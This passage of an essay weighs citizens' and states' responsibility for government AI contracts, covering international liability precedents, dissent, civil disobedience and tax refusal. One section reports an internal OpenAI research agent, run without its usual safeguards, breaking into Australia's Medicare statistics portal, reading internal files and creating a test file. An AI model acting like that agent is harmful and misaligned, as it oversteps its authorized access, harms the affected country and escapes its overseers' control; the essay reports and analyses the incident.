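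The analogy is much weaker on proof. The judges could rely on decades of climate science that governments had approved, while AI researchers disagree about whether a catastrophe is likely. *A landmark climate verdict*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, points out that the court thought scientists could work out each state's total contribution to emissions. A ton of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about the same amount whoever emits it. There is no comparable unit of AI danger, and a contract with strict safety terms might reduce the danger.

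A purchase is also different from a subsidy. The subsidies the judges had in mind are closer to paying oil companies to drill or making fuel artificially cheap. A government that buys diesel for its ambulances is not subsidizing the oil industry in that sense. Under the near-free deals, the labs subsidized the government. The 2025 Pentagon agreements are closer to a subsidy where they pay labs to refine their models, and a grant to build the next model faster would be closer still.

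A foreign government relying on the opinion would therefore do better to complain about weak regulation than about the purchases. The judges expressly included a state's failure to limit what private companies do. Such a complaint against the United States would cover every lab in the country, with or without a federal contract.

### A Soviet satellite in Canada

Countries sometimes agree in advance that a state will pay for damage it causes, whether or not it was careless. On January 24, 1978, the Soviet satellite Kosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada. The Soviet ambassador told Canadian officials there should be no sizeable hazard. Searchers then found debris in the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan, some of it radioactive enough to kill.

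Canada based its claim mainly on the 1972 space liability convention, which makes a launching state "absolutely liable" for damage on the ground, so Canada did not have to show that Soviet engineers had been negligent. It also argued that the satellite's intrusion violated its sovereignty even apart from the damage, and that strict liability was by then a general principle of law for very dangerous activities. The claim and the final settlement are in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981).

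The search and clean-up cost nearly C$14 million. Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70 and in 1981 accepted C$3 million, just over a fifth of the full cost. *After the Fall*, an article in McGill University's law journal, explains that Canada left out what it would have spent on staff and equipment anyway. It also notes that the settlement did not expressly acknowledge Soviet liability. Canada waited three years for partial payment even though liability was strict, the responsible state was known and the debris had Cyrillic lettering on it.

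The 1972 Space Liability Convention counts a state that "procures" a launch as a launching state, so a government that pays a private company to put up a satellite can be liable if the satellite falls on someone. A similar treaty for AI could make a state liable for a training run it paid for. It would not need to cover a state that bought a finished chatbot, just as people who watch satellite television aren't liable for the satellite. No such treaty exists, and the countries with leading labs would have the most to lose by signing one.

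### An OpenAI agent in Australia

Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and messages that the government later gave to parliament. The agent was researching medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it got the Medicare server to carry out its instructions. It read parts of internal files and created a small test file.

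OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by August 12 but didn't tell Australia until September 10, when it emailed an address meant for tips from the public. Staff noticed the email the next day, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. The agent did reach aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and a minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

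Nobody has shown any link between this incident and US contract money. OpenAI said its models were looking up answers during "an internal evaluation", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* for the Australian government's review describes a non-public model doing an internet research task and mentions no government customer. OpenAI had an agreement with the Pentagon at the time, but that is no reason to think the Pentagon paid for this test or knew about it.

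On the public evidence, the break-in was not legally an act of the United States. Australia could complain only that the United States had failed to take care, and it would struggle to show that officials in Washington could have foreseen this breach. Lack of foresight becomes a weaker excuse with each incident, particularly after the attack on Hugging Face the following month. The 2001 articles on prevention would probably not help Australia, because the break-in had no physical consequences. Australia could borrow Canada's argument that a trespass is enough, but governments disagree about whether entering a computer violates a country's sovereignty, and the argument applies only if the trespasser is a state.

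Australia directed its response at OpenAI. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and OpenAI apologized and promised an Australian task force to prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). In November, the government announced a new AI regulator that could penalize companies for reporting incidents slowly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government's review also suggested making it a crime to fail to prevent harm by one's own AI model. The offense would apply to companies that had not taken reasonable steps, a standard close to the due diligence that international law expects of states. The federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation.

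These laws may not protect Australians much from a model that an American company trains and tests in America. Australia can fine OpenAI or keep it out of the Australian market, but only the United States can inspect a laboratory in San Francisco without the company's permission. Australia could most reasonably ask Washington to make American labs report such incidents to the US government at once, so that it can warn the country affected. OpenAI had found the breach by August 12, so under such a rule Washington could have warned Australia about four weeks before the company's email.

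### Paying for a harm that few would survive

Compensation is meant to put victims in the position they would have been in without the harm. This is impossible for people who have died, so their families usually receive the money instead. After a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone, there might be no families, courts or American treasury left. Pasternak's way of dividing a state's debts among its citizens assumes that the state and most of its citizens survive.

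If a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to collect compensation, and no state or company could pay more than a small fraction of it anyway. At $1 million for each of eight billion lives, the bill would be $8,000 trillion, or about 70 times what the world produces in a year. The threat of having to pay would therefore not deter states and companies from taking the risk as much as it should. The International Law Commission adopted principles in 2006 under which operators of hazardous activities should carry insurance, but the same catastrophe would ruin the insurer.

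A state could instead compensate people for the risk before any harm occurs. If the purchases raised the chance of everyone's death by one in a million, the expected loss at $1 million a life would be $8 billion, or $1 per person. That is ten times the combined ceiling on the four Pentagon agreements, but still affordable. However, nobody knows whether the purchases raise the risk by that much, or at all. Paying people would also not amount to getting their consent, because they would have had no chance to refuse.

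The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has suggested making companies pay extra for smaller accidents, based on how easily each could have become a disaster too large to compensate. OpenAI might then owe a great deal for the Medicare break-in, even though the break-in did little damage. This would give labs a reason to fear near misses, when compensation is still possible. However, courts would have to guess at the size of a disaster that didn't happen. International law also does not normally allow punitive damages between states, so the idea would have to work through national courts.

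If a catastrophe left many survivors, they would need food, medicine and working power stations more than a judgment against the United States. Under Miller's ground of capacity, the duty to provide these would fall on whichever countries still could, including ones that had never bought from a lab. Even if the United States had a valid plea of necessity, it might still owe compensation for the damage, but it might be unable to pay. It can more usefully spend money on other countries' safety now, for example by helping them test new models and protect their hospitals and power grids.

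## What citizens who object should do

A citizen who thinks the AI contracts endanger people can't rewrite them alone, but she may hope that opposing them at least frees her from responsibility for them. Drivers in Massachusetts, the only state to vote against Richard Nixon in 1972, made a similar claim with bumper stickers that read "Don't blame me".

### Whether dissent clears a citizen

Zheng (2020), in *#NotAllMen and #NotMyPresident*, sets out what philosophers think moral disassociation from a group's wrongdoing requires. Howard McGary holds that people can be liable for their group's unjust practice if they fail to disassociate themselves from it. This usually means acting against the practice and refusing to benefit from it further. Denouncing it is enough only if they can do nothing else. Tracy Isaacs thinks employees must be willing to risk their jobs. Juha Räikkä thinks opposition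 excuses a person only if it is reasonably effective and does not come too late.

By these standards, posting "not in my name" would absolve few people of responsibility. But a citizen can't refuse every benefit of the AI contracts. She could turn down a job that depends on them, but she can't opt out of being defended by an army that uses Claude or Grok. It seems fair to expect her to give up only the benefits she can refuse without unreasonable hardship.

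Zheng accepts that dissent can remove blame but denies that it removes remedial responsibility. She describes the liberal suburbs of Boston from the 1960s on, where residents pledged in writing not to discriminate when selling or renting out their homes. Local zoning rules allowed only single-family houses on plots of at least an acre, which few Black families could afford, and many residents fought plans for cheaper housing. The suburbs stayed segregated even though these residents had distanced themselves from racists.

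The view that opponents of the AI deals have the same duty as supporters is convincing, since remedial responsibility doesn't depend on fault. An opponent may already have done much of her share, which makes the equal duty less unfair than it may seem. If she has spent a year campaigning for safety tests, she has less left to do than a neighbor who has only just heard of them.

Dissent can also weaken the government's case. LSE's *What's the Point of Protest?* (2023) discusses the philosopher Jonathan Parry's view that people who marched under the slogan "Not in Our Name" were rejecting the use of their own security to justify the Iraq war. The article disputes this reading of the slogan, but the idea fits the AI deals well because officials say they protect Americans. A citizen who says she doesn't want that protection slightly weakens this justification, though officials can still point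 to everyone who does want it.

### How much each person should do

Iris Marion Young developed her account of shared responsibility by thinking about sweatshops. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) describes how the retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through an American importer, which dealt with a Philippine exporter, which hired a contractor. The contractor spread the work among factories, which passed some of it to people sewing at home. Most people in such a chain follow ordinary business rules and nobody directs all of it, but the workers at the end suffer, which Young calls structural injustice.

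In Young's social connection model, people who take part in a process that produces injustice aren't necessarily to blame for it, but they have a duty to change it. They can fulfill that duty only by acting with others, because one shopper who boycotts a store won't improve conditions at the factory that supplies it. Young still blames people who do specific wrongs, such as a manager who hires thugs to beat workers.

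The AI race resembles the clothing trade in some ways. Labs speed up because their rivals do, investors expect growth, and officials want the newest models. But the race is less anonymous, since a few executives and officials make many of the important decisions. Young's model therefore suits ordinary citizens better than it suits Hegseth or the head of a lab.

Young also ties the duty to act too closely to taking part in the race. A retired computer scientist in Norway who could help design better safety tests may have a reason to do so even if she has no connection to it.

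In her posthumous book *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Young offers four guides to how much a person should do. Power is a person's influence over the process, and a Pentagon agreements officer has far more than most voters. Privilege is how easily a person can act without hardship, so Young would expect more from a retired lawyer with free evenings than from a nurse with two jobs. Interest is a person's stake in changing the process. Collective ability is the capacity to organize with others, which a member of a federal employees' union already has.

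The remaining guide is interest, meaning what a person stands to gain from change. Young thinks even the victims of an injustice share responsibility for ending it, partly because they have the most to gain. Interest does little to distinguish between people with AI, because a global catastrophe would threaten everyone, but it gives people outside the United States a reason to organize too.

### What lawful acts have achieved

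The table lists lawful acts roughly from the least costly to the most. The costs are estimates.

| Act | Likely cost | Recent example | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | An hour or two | Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 | Adam Smith, a senior Democrat, promised to look closely at defense contracts, but the new majorities do not take over until January |
| Writing to a representative | An hour | Senator Warren wrote to the Pentagon about Grok in 2025 and 2026 | The Pentagon kept Grok |
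| Commenting on draft contract terms | An evening or more | GSA invited comments on its AI clause in 2026 | GSA rewrote the clause |
| Joining an organization | A few hours a month | A sellers' association commented on the clause | Several of its requests match GSA's changes |
| Requesting records, and suing if refused | Little for a request, but months and a lawyer for a suit | The Intercept sued for the Pentagon's AI contracts with help from a legal group | The public saw hundreds of pages, many heavily redacted |
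| Refusing to work on the deals | Possibly a job | Matthew Johnson, who led the Pentagon's responsible-AI team, stepped down in February 2026, partly over safety | The Pentagon kept Grok |

None of these examples shows an ordinary citizen changing a contract. Warren's letters show only what a representative can do when she takes up an issue. A senator can at least ask publicly for answers, and she may be more likely to do so if voters have written to her about the issue.

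The GSA comment round has the clearest result. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) reports that industry heavily criticized the first draft. In response, GSA extended the comment deadline to April 3 and postponed the clause. It published a new version in June, and Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that GSA said it based the changes on the comments.

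That is good evidence that comments mattered, but not that any particular comment did. The Coalition for Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, asked GSA in its *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* to exclude incidental uses of AI, relax its ban on foreign components and protect companies' existing intellectual property. The June draft did all three. But other companies could have made the same requests, or GSA's staff might have noticed the problems themselves.

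Sellers and worried citizens sometimes want the same thing. The Coalition for Government Procurement pointed out that AI models have guardrails against giving instructions for building weapons, and it asked GSA to clarify that its rule against refusals would not prohibit essential safety safeguards. A citizen could have supported this request without caring about the companies' profits.

She would have had to raise other concerns herself. GSA asked five questions about the June draft, on matters such as the clause's scope, each supplier's duties and the risks of foreign control, according to Crowell & Moring. None concerned whether outsiders should test a model for dangerous abilities before release. GSA also held a three-hour public listening session in Washington, which would have been much easier for a lobbyist to attend than for a nurse in Ohio. The sellers' association commented again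 on the last day of the second round, in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). Few citizens have time to follow a contract clause for months, which is a good reason to join an organization that can.

Refusing to work on the deals requires a greater sacrifice, and the employer may just find someone else, as the Pentagon did when Anthropic refused its terms. A refusal is more likely to work if the person has rare skills or if colleagues refuse too. Even if it fails, an engineer who refuses avoids doing the work herself, and she meets Isaacs' demanding standard if she risks her job.

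### Cities and states

A citizen usually has more influence over a city's purchases than over the Pentagon's. OpenAI's October 2026 agreement is open to state, local and tribal governments, so a town council may have to decide whether to use it. If 20 residents of a town of 15,000 go to the council meeting, they may be most of the audience, whereas the same proportion of Americans would be about 450,000 people.

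In April 2003, according to Young, Milwaukee's council voted unanimously to buy clothing for city staff only from manufacturers that met certain labor conditions. Residents could similarly ask their council to buy AI only from labs that let outsiders test new models.

A lab has much less reason to listen to a town than to the federal government, but towns would have more influence if many of them adopted the same terms, or if a large state did so first.

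On November 17, 2026, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the state's AI safety laws and develop policy proposals, according to Crowell & Moring. A New Yorker who wants labs to test their models more carefully might do better to support that work than to oppose her town's chatbot subscription, because a state law can bind a lab that never sells to the government.

### Protest that changes nothing

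Sometimes nothing a citizen does seems likely to work. *Symbolic protest and calculated silence* (Hill, 1991) describes two common reactions to protest in such cases. Some people think nobody should stand by silently, and admire those who speak out at risk to themselves. Others think a protest that helps nobody is foolish, and suspect that the protesters only want to feel pure.

According to Zheng, Hill thinks symbolic protest can disassociate a person from a wrong, but only if she has no chance to oppose it in a way that might work. She must also sincerely condemn the wrong and do so openly, though Hill finds it self-righteous to keep announcing that she is not like the others. Räikkä is stricter and denies that purely symbolic protest excuses anyone.

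Hill's condition seems right, and it means most objectors to the AI deals can't rely on symbolic protest alone, because they can join a group, speak to their council or comment when an agency asks for views. His defense applies better to someone who objects to a secret clause in a Pentagon contract, since she can't challenge its wording or even be sure it exists. Protesting outside a military base may be one of the few things she can do. The protest may also have effects she didn't expect, such as prompting an official who shares her doubts to speak up.

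### When lawful means are not enough

In *A Duty to Resist* (2018), the philosopher Candice Delmas argues that people sometimes have a duty to break the law, not just permission. She starts from four familiar reasons for obeying it: supporting just institutions, doing one's fair share, helping people in danger and being loyal to one's political community. She argues that when a society is unjust, these also become reasons to resist. According to Northeastern University's description of the book, this can be true even in legitimate states, and the resistance may be covert, offensive or occasionally violent.

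A reviewer of *A Duty to Resist* complains that Delmas never makes clear how the duty to resist relates to the traditional arguments for obeying the law. *Getting the duty to resist right* (2023) also objects to basing a duty to disobey on the same grounds as the duty to obey. Delmas has a reasonable answer in simple cases. If we should obey speed limits to protect people, then protecting people is also a reason to break one when driving a dying passenger to hospital.

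The duty to help people in danger fits the AI race best. It applies when the danger is real and the act is likely to reduce it. Breaking into a data center would hurt or frighten people and probably turn the public against the cause, while the labs continued their work elsewhere. An official who leaked the redacted "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's contract would have a better case, because the leak would give voters information they need to judge the deal. But it might endanger soldiers if the government had a good reason for the redaction, so she should first try taking the section to members of Congress or an inspector general.

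At present, Delmas' argument doesn't seem to give ordinary citizens a duty to break the law over the deals. The harm is uncertain, and citizens have barely tried the lawful options. GSA's comment rounds produced changes, mostly at the request of companies, and the new Congress has not yet had a chance to demand the contracts. If Congress refused to look at them and the evidence of danger grew, the case for disobedience would be stronger.

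### Why this cause and not another

Citizens are connected to thousands of things their government does. Someone who gave one minute a year to each of 3,000 policies would spend 50 hours on them and probably achieve nothing. Young says it is too much to expect most people to work on every injustice they share responsibility for. In her book, she lets people decide how much they can do, although others may criticize them for doing too little or for choosing methods that don't work.

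The AI deals could deserve priority because few other policies matter as much if there is even a 1% chance that the race will kill everyone. They could also be more urgent, since agencies are still deciding how to use these products and will find it harder to change course once they depend on them. But other harms are certain and have victims who need help today. A nurse who knows that her hospital is dangerously short of staff may save more lives by campaigning for more staff.

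It isn't plausible that every taxpayer should make the AI contracts their main cause. People with relevant skills or influence, such as security experts, procurement lawyers and lab employees, have a stronger reason to do so. Others could do something small, like asking a council candidate what safety tests the city requires, and spend most of their time on another cause.

Citizens who give the race priority should consider asking for a law that makes every lab pass outside tests before releasing a model. Such a law would do more to slow the race than ending one lab's contract, even if the government kept buying from all the labs. Anthropic kept growing quickly after it lost the Pentagon's business, so ending a single contract might barely slow the race.

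## Refusing taxes over AI spending

A citizen who has joined a campaign and written to her senator may still hate paying for the AI contracts, and she could refuse to pay. Some Americans already refuse to pay federal taxes because of military spending, a practice they call war tax resistance. Their experience is the best guide to what would happen if someone did the same over AI.

### War tax resistance

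In July 1846, the writer Henry David Thoreau spent a night in jail in Concord, Massachusetts, because he had stopped paying the state's poll tax, a flat tax on adult men. The jailer let him out after somebody else paid it. In the essay now known as "Civil Disobedience" (1849), Thoreau objected to slavery and to the American war against Mexico. He did not think people had to spend their lives fighting injustice, but he wanted to make sure "that I do not lend myself to the wrong which I condemn".

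Thoreau refused a tax because he wanted to withdraw his allegiance from the state, not to keep his own money away from the army. He went on paying the highway tax, and he wrote that he did not care to trace whether his dollar bought a musket.

Most resisters today have the narrower aim of not paying for war. Ed Hedemann, an 81-year-old freelancer in Brooklyn, refused to be drafted for Vietnam and then decided it would be inconsistent to pay for other people to go. He has paid no federal income tax since 1970 and told Fortune (2026) that he has withheld about $85,000. A longtime resister quoted by Community Peacemaker Teams (2026), a Christian peace group, asks, if killing is wrong, "how can it be right to pay someone else to do it?" Many resisters don't object to tax itself. Em Jacoby, who manages a fund for resisters in New England, said in WTTW News' *Interest in War Tax Resistance on the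 Rise* (2026) that they want their money to go to their communities instead.

Interest in tax refusal has grown since the war with Iran began. One tax resisters' group told WTTW News that its website had 40,000 annual visitors before the war in Gaza, 400,000 in 2025 and 380,000 in roughly the first four months of 2026, though most visitors probably still pay their taxes. In *Trump's Illegal War in Iran Is Financed by Your Taxes* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, Eric Boehm announced that he had stopped paying federal income tax because Congress would not use its control of spending to stop the war. He called his refusal "a moral calculation rather than a fiscal one" and accepted that his payments hardly mattered to the budget.

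Some resisters keep their taxable income low enough that they owe no income tax, which the War Resisters League notes is legal. In 2026, a single person can earn about $16,000 a year before owing income tax, though payroll taxes still apply. Others file an honest return but don't pay some or all of what they owe. They may give the money to a charity or put it in an escrow account, which holds it until the dispute is over.

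Anyone who withholds only the military share has to decide how big it is. The War Resisters League puts it at about half of the government's general fund, which excludes the payroll taxes that pay for Social Security. The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025) shows that the Defense Department's military spending was $868 billion in fiscal 2025, about 12% of the government's total outlays of $7.01 trillion.

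Resisters have also tried to change the law. Since 1972, members of Congress have repeatedly introduced a bill to create a peace tax fund, but it has never passed. Conscientious objectors would pay their full income, estate and gift taxes into the fund, which the government could spend only on non-military purposes. The Pentagon's AI agreements would count as military under the bill, but most of GSA's civilian deals would not.

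The fund would not necessarily shrink the military. If objectors' taxes put an extra $1 billion into schools, Congress could move $1 billion of other people's taxes from schools to the army. Supporters of the bill mainly want objectors to be able to pay tax with a clear conscience. The bill might allow that for someone who cares where her own money goes, though it probably would not have satisfied Thoreau.

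### How courts have answered

American courts have consistently rejected these claims. Canopy Forum's *Leave Your Conscience at the Court* (2023) reports that by the end of the 1970s, a federal appeals court had told Quaker objectors that income tax did not unreasonably burden their religion, because people had to pay it whatever their beliefs.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Lee* (1982). Lee, an Amish farmer and carpenter who employed other Amish people, did not pay Social Security taxes for his workers because he believed his community had a religious duty to look after its own members. The government billed him for more than $27,000. He paid $91 and sued for a refund.

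The justices accepted that paying would violate Lee's faith but unanimously ruled against him. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that if Lee won, someone who thought war was a sin would have an equally good claim to withhold the military share of her income tax. He concluded that the tax system "could not function" if religious groups could challenge it because of how the government spent the money.

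Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but thought Burger had exaggerated the danger of exempting the Amish. They had their own welfare system, and the government would have saved more in benefits than it lost in tax. But Stevens noted that the usual objector to government spending has no equivalent benefits to give up. Someone who objects to the AI contracts, for example, can't give up her share of national defense. Stevens also did not want officials to have to judge which religious objections deserved an exemption. Officials would face a similar difficulty in deciding whether a fear of AI deserved more respect than a fear of vaccines.

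The Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993 allows the federal government to substantially burden someone's religious practice only if doing so is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. Priscilla Adams, a Quaker, relied on the act in *Adams v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1999), but the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against her. The Second Circuit rejected a similar claim the same year.

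Daniel Jenkins made another, more careful attempt by putting the disputed part of his tax in escrow and telling the government it could have the money for non-military spending, according to a brief published by the campaign group CPTI. In CPTI's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, his lawyers answered the objection that such a plan was unworkable by pointing out that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) already keeps Social Security taxes separate and lets taxpayers direct a small sum to presidential campaigns. The plan also had a precedent in an 1814 New York law that reserved money collected from Quakers for education and charity instead of the militia.

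Jenkins' proposal shows that the government could keep the money separate, but it doesn't resolve Burger's worry about how many other groups would ask for the same thing. In *Jenkins v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue Service* (2007), the Second Circuit accepted that Jenkins was sincere but ruled against him and upheld a $5,000 penalty for making a frivolous argument. The judges thought he should have known better because he had lost on a similar claim in the 1980s.

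Someone who refused taxes over AI spending would have an even weaker case, because the 1993 act protects only religious practice and most fears about AI are secular. A Quaker could say that her faith forbids her to pay for AI weapons, but Adams and Jenkins made the same kind of claim and lost.

European human-rights bodies have treated refusing to pay tax differently from refusing to serve in the army. In *C. v. United Kingdom* (1983), a Quaker objected to funding the military through taxes. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints, rejected the case, reasoning that the duty to pay tax is general and doesn't in itself require anyone to act against their conscience. In *Bayatyan v. Armenia* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights held by 16 votes to one that Armenia had violated a Jehovah's Witness's freedom of conscience by imprisoning him for refusing military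 service. He had offered to do civilian work instead, but Armenia had no such program.

The distinction between conscripts and taxpayers is sensible because a conscript has to carry the rifle himself, while a taxpayer pays into a fund that other people decide how to spend. A conscript can also do other work of similar value, such as working in a hospital. An engineer whom the army ordered to adapt an AI model for targeting would be closer to Bayatyan's position than any taxpayer is, although a civilian engineer could resign.

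### What a refuser risks

The penalties depend mostly on how someone refuses:

| What she does | What she risks |
|---|---|
| Files an honest return but doesn't pay | 0.5% of the unpaid tax each month, up to 25%, plus interest |
| Doesn't file | 5% of the unpaid tax each month, up to 25%, plus interest |
| Files a return that relies on an argument the IRS lists as frivolous | A $5,000 penalty |
| Takes a frivolous argument to the Tax Court | A penalty of up to $25,000 |
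| Willfully fails to file or pay | Up to a year in prison and a fine |

At the monthly penalty rates given in IBTimes UK's *Americans Are Refusing To Pay Taxes In Protest Over Iran War*, someone who files on time but withholds $10,000 would owe an extra $50 a month before interest. The IRS can also keep their future refunds, put a claim on their property, and take money from their wages or bank account. An archived IRS page, *Penalties for Pursuing Frivolous Tax Arguments*, lists one objection to military spending among the arguments that can lead to a penalty.

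A tax resister may eventually give the government far more than if she had paid on time. According to WWRN's *U.S. judge issues a mixed ruling in Quaker tax case*, Adams' debt of $20,152 for the years 1986 to 1996 had grown to $49,188. A resister's employer can get into trouble as well. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that Adams' employer, a Quaker organization, put part of her pay in escrow but refused to deduct the tax debt from her wages for the IRS, which then sought a penalty of more than $21,000 from the organization.

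Prison is possible but seems unlikely for someone who is open about refusing. *War Tax Resistance Is Not a Gesture*, a blog post that gives no sources for its figures, claims that the government has prosecuted only one war tax resister since 1973. The risk is higher for people who lie on their forms or hide their income, because tax evasion generally involves some attempt to mislead the government. It carries up to five years in prison.

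### Seventy-six cents

At their full ceilings, the four Pentagon agreements would cost $400 million a year if they all ran for two years. In fiscal 2025, federal receipts were $5.235 trillion, according to the Congressional Budget Office. The agreements' share of each $10,000 in federal tax is therefore:

**$400 million ÷ $5.235 trillion × $10,000 = $0.76**

Receipts rose to $5.40 trillion in fiscal 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). That would reduce the share to 74 cents. The table uses 2025 receipts to compare the share with what a war tax resister objects to.

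| Spending | Yearly cost | Share of each $10,000 in federal tax |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon AI agreements at their guaranteed minimum | $4 million | Less than 1 cent |
| Pentagon AI agreements at their full ceiling | $400 million | 76 cents |
| All of the Defense Department's military spending | $868 billion | $1,658 |

The sum stays small under other assumptions. The figures above are calculated as if taxes covered the whole cost, but the government borrowed about a quarter of what it spent in 2025. Excluding the borrowed portion gives 57 cents. Counting only individual income tax raises the share to about $1.50. If agencies spent $670 million a year on Claude under Anthropic's new civilian deal, that would add roughly another $1.25.

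Withholding the 76 cents from a $10,000 tax bill would not reduce what the labs receive. The Treasury would pool the remaining $9,999.24 with everyone else's taxes, and 76 cents of it, to the nearest cent, would still go to the AI agreements. A taxpayer who wants none of her money to reach the labs would have to pay no federal tax.

Even then, the Pentagon could spend just as much on AI, because Congress sets its budget and the Treasury borrows whatever taxes don't cover. The deficit in fiscal 2026 was $1.99 trillion, or about $63,000 every second, so the government could easily borrow the 76 cents one person withholds. If ten million people each withheld that amount, the shortfall would be $7.6 million. The AI agreements would lose money only if they were cut by officials or Congress, who might cut national parks instead.

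The legal risk is out of proportion to the sum withheld. The late-payment penalty on 76 cents would be at most 19 cents. But if the refuser claimed on her return that the law entitled her to withhold the money, and the IRS treated the claim as frivolous, she would face a $5,000 penalty, more than 6,000 times the amount in dispute.

### Whether AI spending is like war spending

War tax resisters object to killing that the government intends and that is certain to happen in a war. The labs don't intend to kill anyone by racing, and experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

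The resister's question about paying someone else to kill also applies to AI, because if it is wrong to put everyone's life at risk, it may also be wrong to pay a company to do so. But that follows only if the payment is for the dangerous activity. A pacifist can reasonably see preparing for war as the whole purpose of the armed forces, even though their budget also covers doctors and housing. It is harder to describe buying ChatGPT so that officials can summarize documents as paying for the AI race.

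The size of the risk matters too. If the Pentagon agreements added a one-in-a-million chance of everyone's death, as in the earlier illustration, 76 cents of the $800 million would account for about 0.0000076 expected deaths. Driving in the United States causes a little over one death per 100 million miles, so driving about 600 miles creates a similar risk of death. Few people think they must give up driving for that reason. Someone who thought the agreements added far more risk would have a stronger case for refusing, but would need some evidence for that belief.

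An objection to how the military uses AI is much closer to ordinary war tax resistance. Someone who refuses tax because US Central Command reportedly used Claude to help choose targets in Iran is objecting to actual killing. Her objection doesn't depend on a theory about superintelligence, and it concerns the cost of the war rather than the price of the software.

### Conscience, fairness and publicity

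The philosopher Kimberley Brownlee argues in *Conscience and Conviction* (2012) that people who break the law openly for moral reasons can have a better claim to society's respect than people who quietly refuse to take part. She thinks a sincere conviction has to show in how a person lives. The person should also judge others by the same standard, accept the risks of acting on the conviction, and be willing to explain it.

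Someone who refuses taxes over AI spending could meet these conditions, but she would have to do more than withhold 76 cents. She would have to say publicly what she was doing and why. She would also need to look at her other spending, since a $20-a-month chatbot subscription pays a lab $240 a year, about 300 times the amount she is withholding.

One objection to refusing is that it is unfair to other taxpayers, who cover the shortfall while the refuser still uses the roads and courts. This objection is weak when she withholds 76 cents and gives it to charity, but it is stronger against the general practice. If everyone could withhold tax for whatever they opposed, people who paid more tax would have more influence, whereas elections give each citizen one vote. Someone with a $1 million tax bill could withhold $76 over AI, a nurse who owed $5,000 could withhold 38 cents, and a citizen too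 poor to owe any tax could withhold nothing.

A defender of tax refusal could answer that people owe their fair share only if the arrangement is fair, and that a government breaks its terms when it helps endanger everyone without asking them. That would be a good reply if the danger were clear and Congress refused to discuss it. It is less convincing while citizens can still press a new Congress to examine the contracts.

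Public refusal can draw attention to an issue, especially when the person refusing has something to lose. But one taxpayer's share of the AI contracts is about the price of a stamp, and a protester who announced that she was withholding it might persuade people that the contracts don't matter. She could avoid this by refusing all her tax, as Hedemann does, or by saying, like Thoreau, that she was withdrawing her allegiance. She would then be refusing to support hospitals and courts over a tiny part of the budget, and would need to explain why the AI contracts justified that.

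A taxpayer who is deeply troubled by the deals may be justified in a small, open refusal if she files honestly and accepts the penalty. A duty to refuse is much harder to defend. The most cautious method, earning too little to owe income tax, would cost her far more than the tax it avoids. A single nurse earning $80,000 would have to give up about $64,000 a year in pay to avoid around $9,000 in income tax, of which roughly 70 cents would have gone to the Pentagon's AI agreements.

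There appears to be no publicly reported case of anyone refusing tax specifically over government AI contracts, though someone may have done so without telling a reporter. The refusers IBTimes UK described in 2026 mostly objected to the conflict with Iran, immigration enforcement or federal spending in general. People who withhold the whole military share of their taxes are withholding money for the Pentagon's AI agreements along with everything else the department buys.
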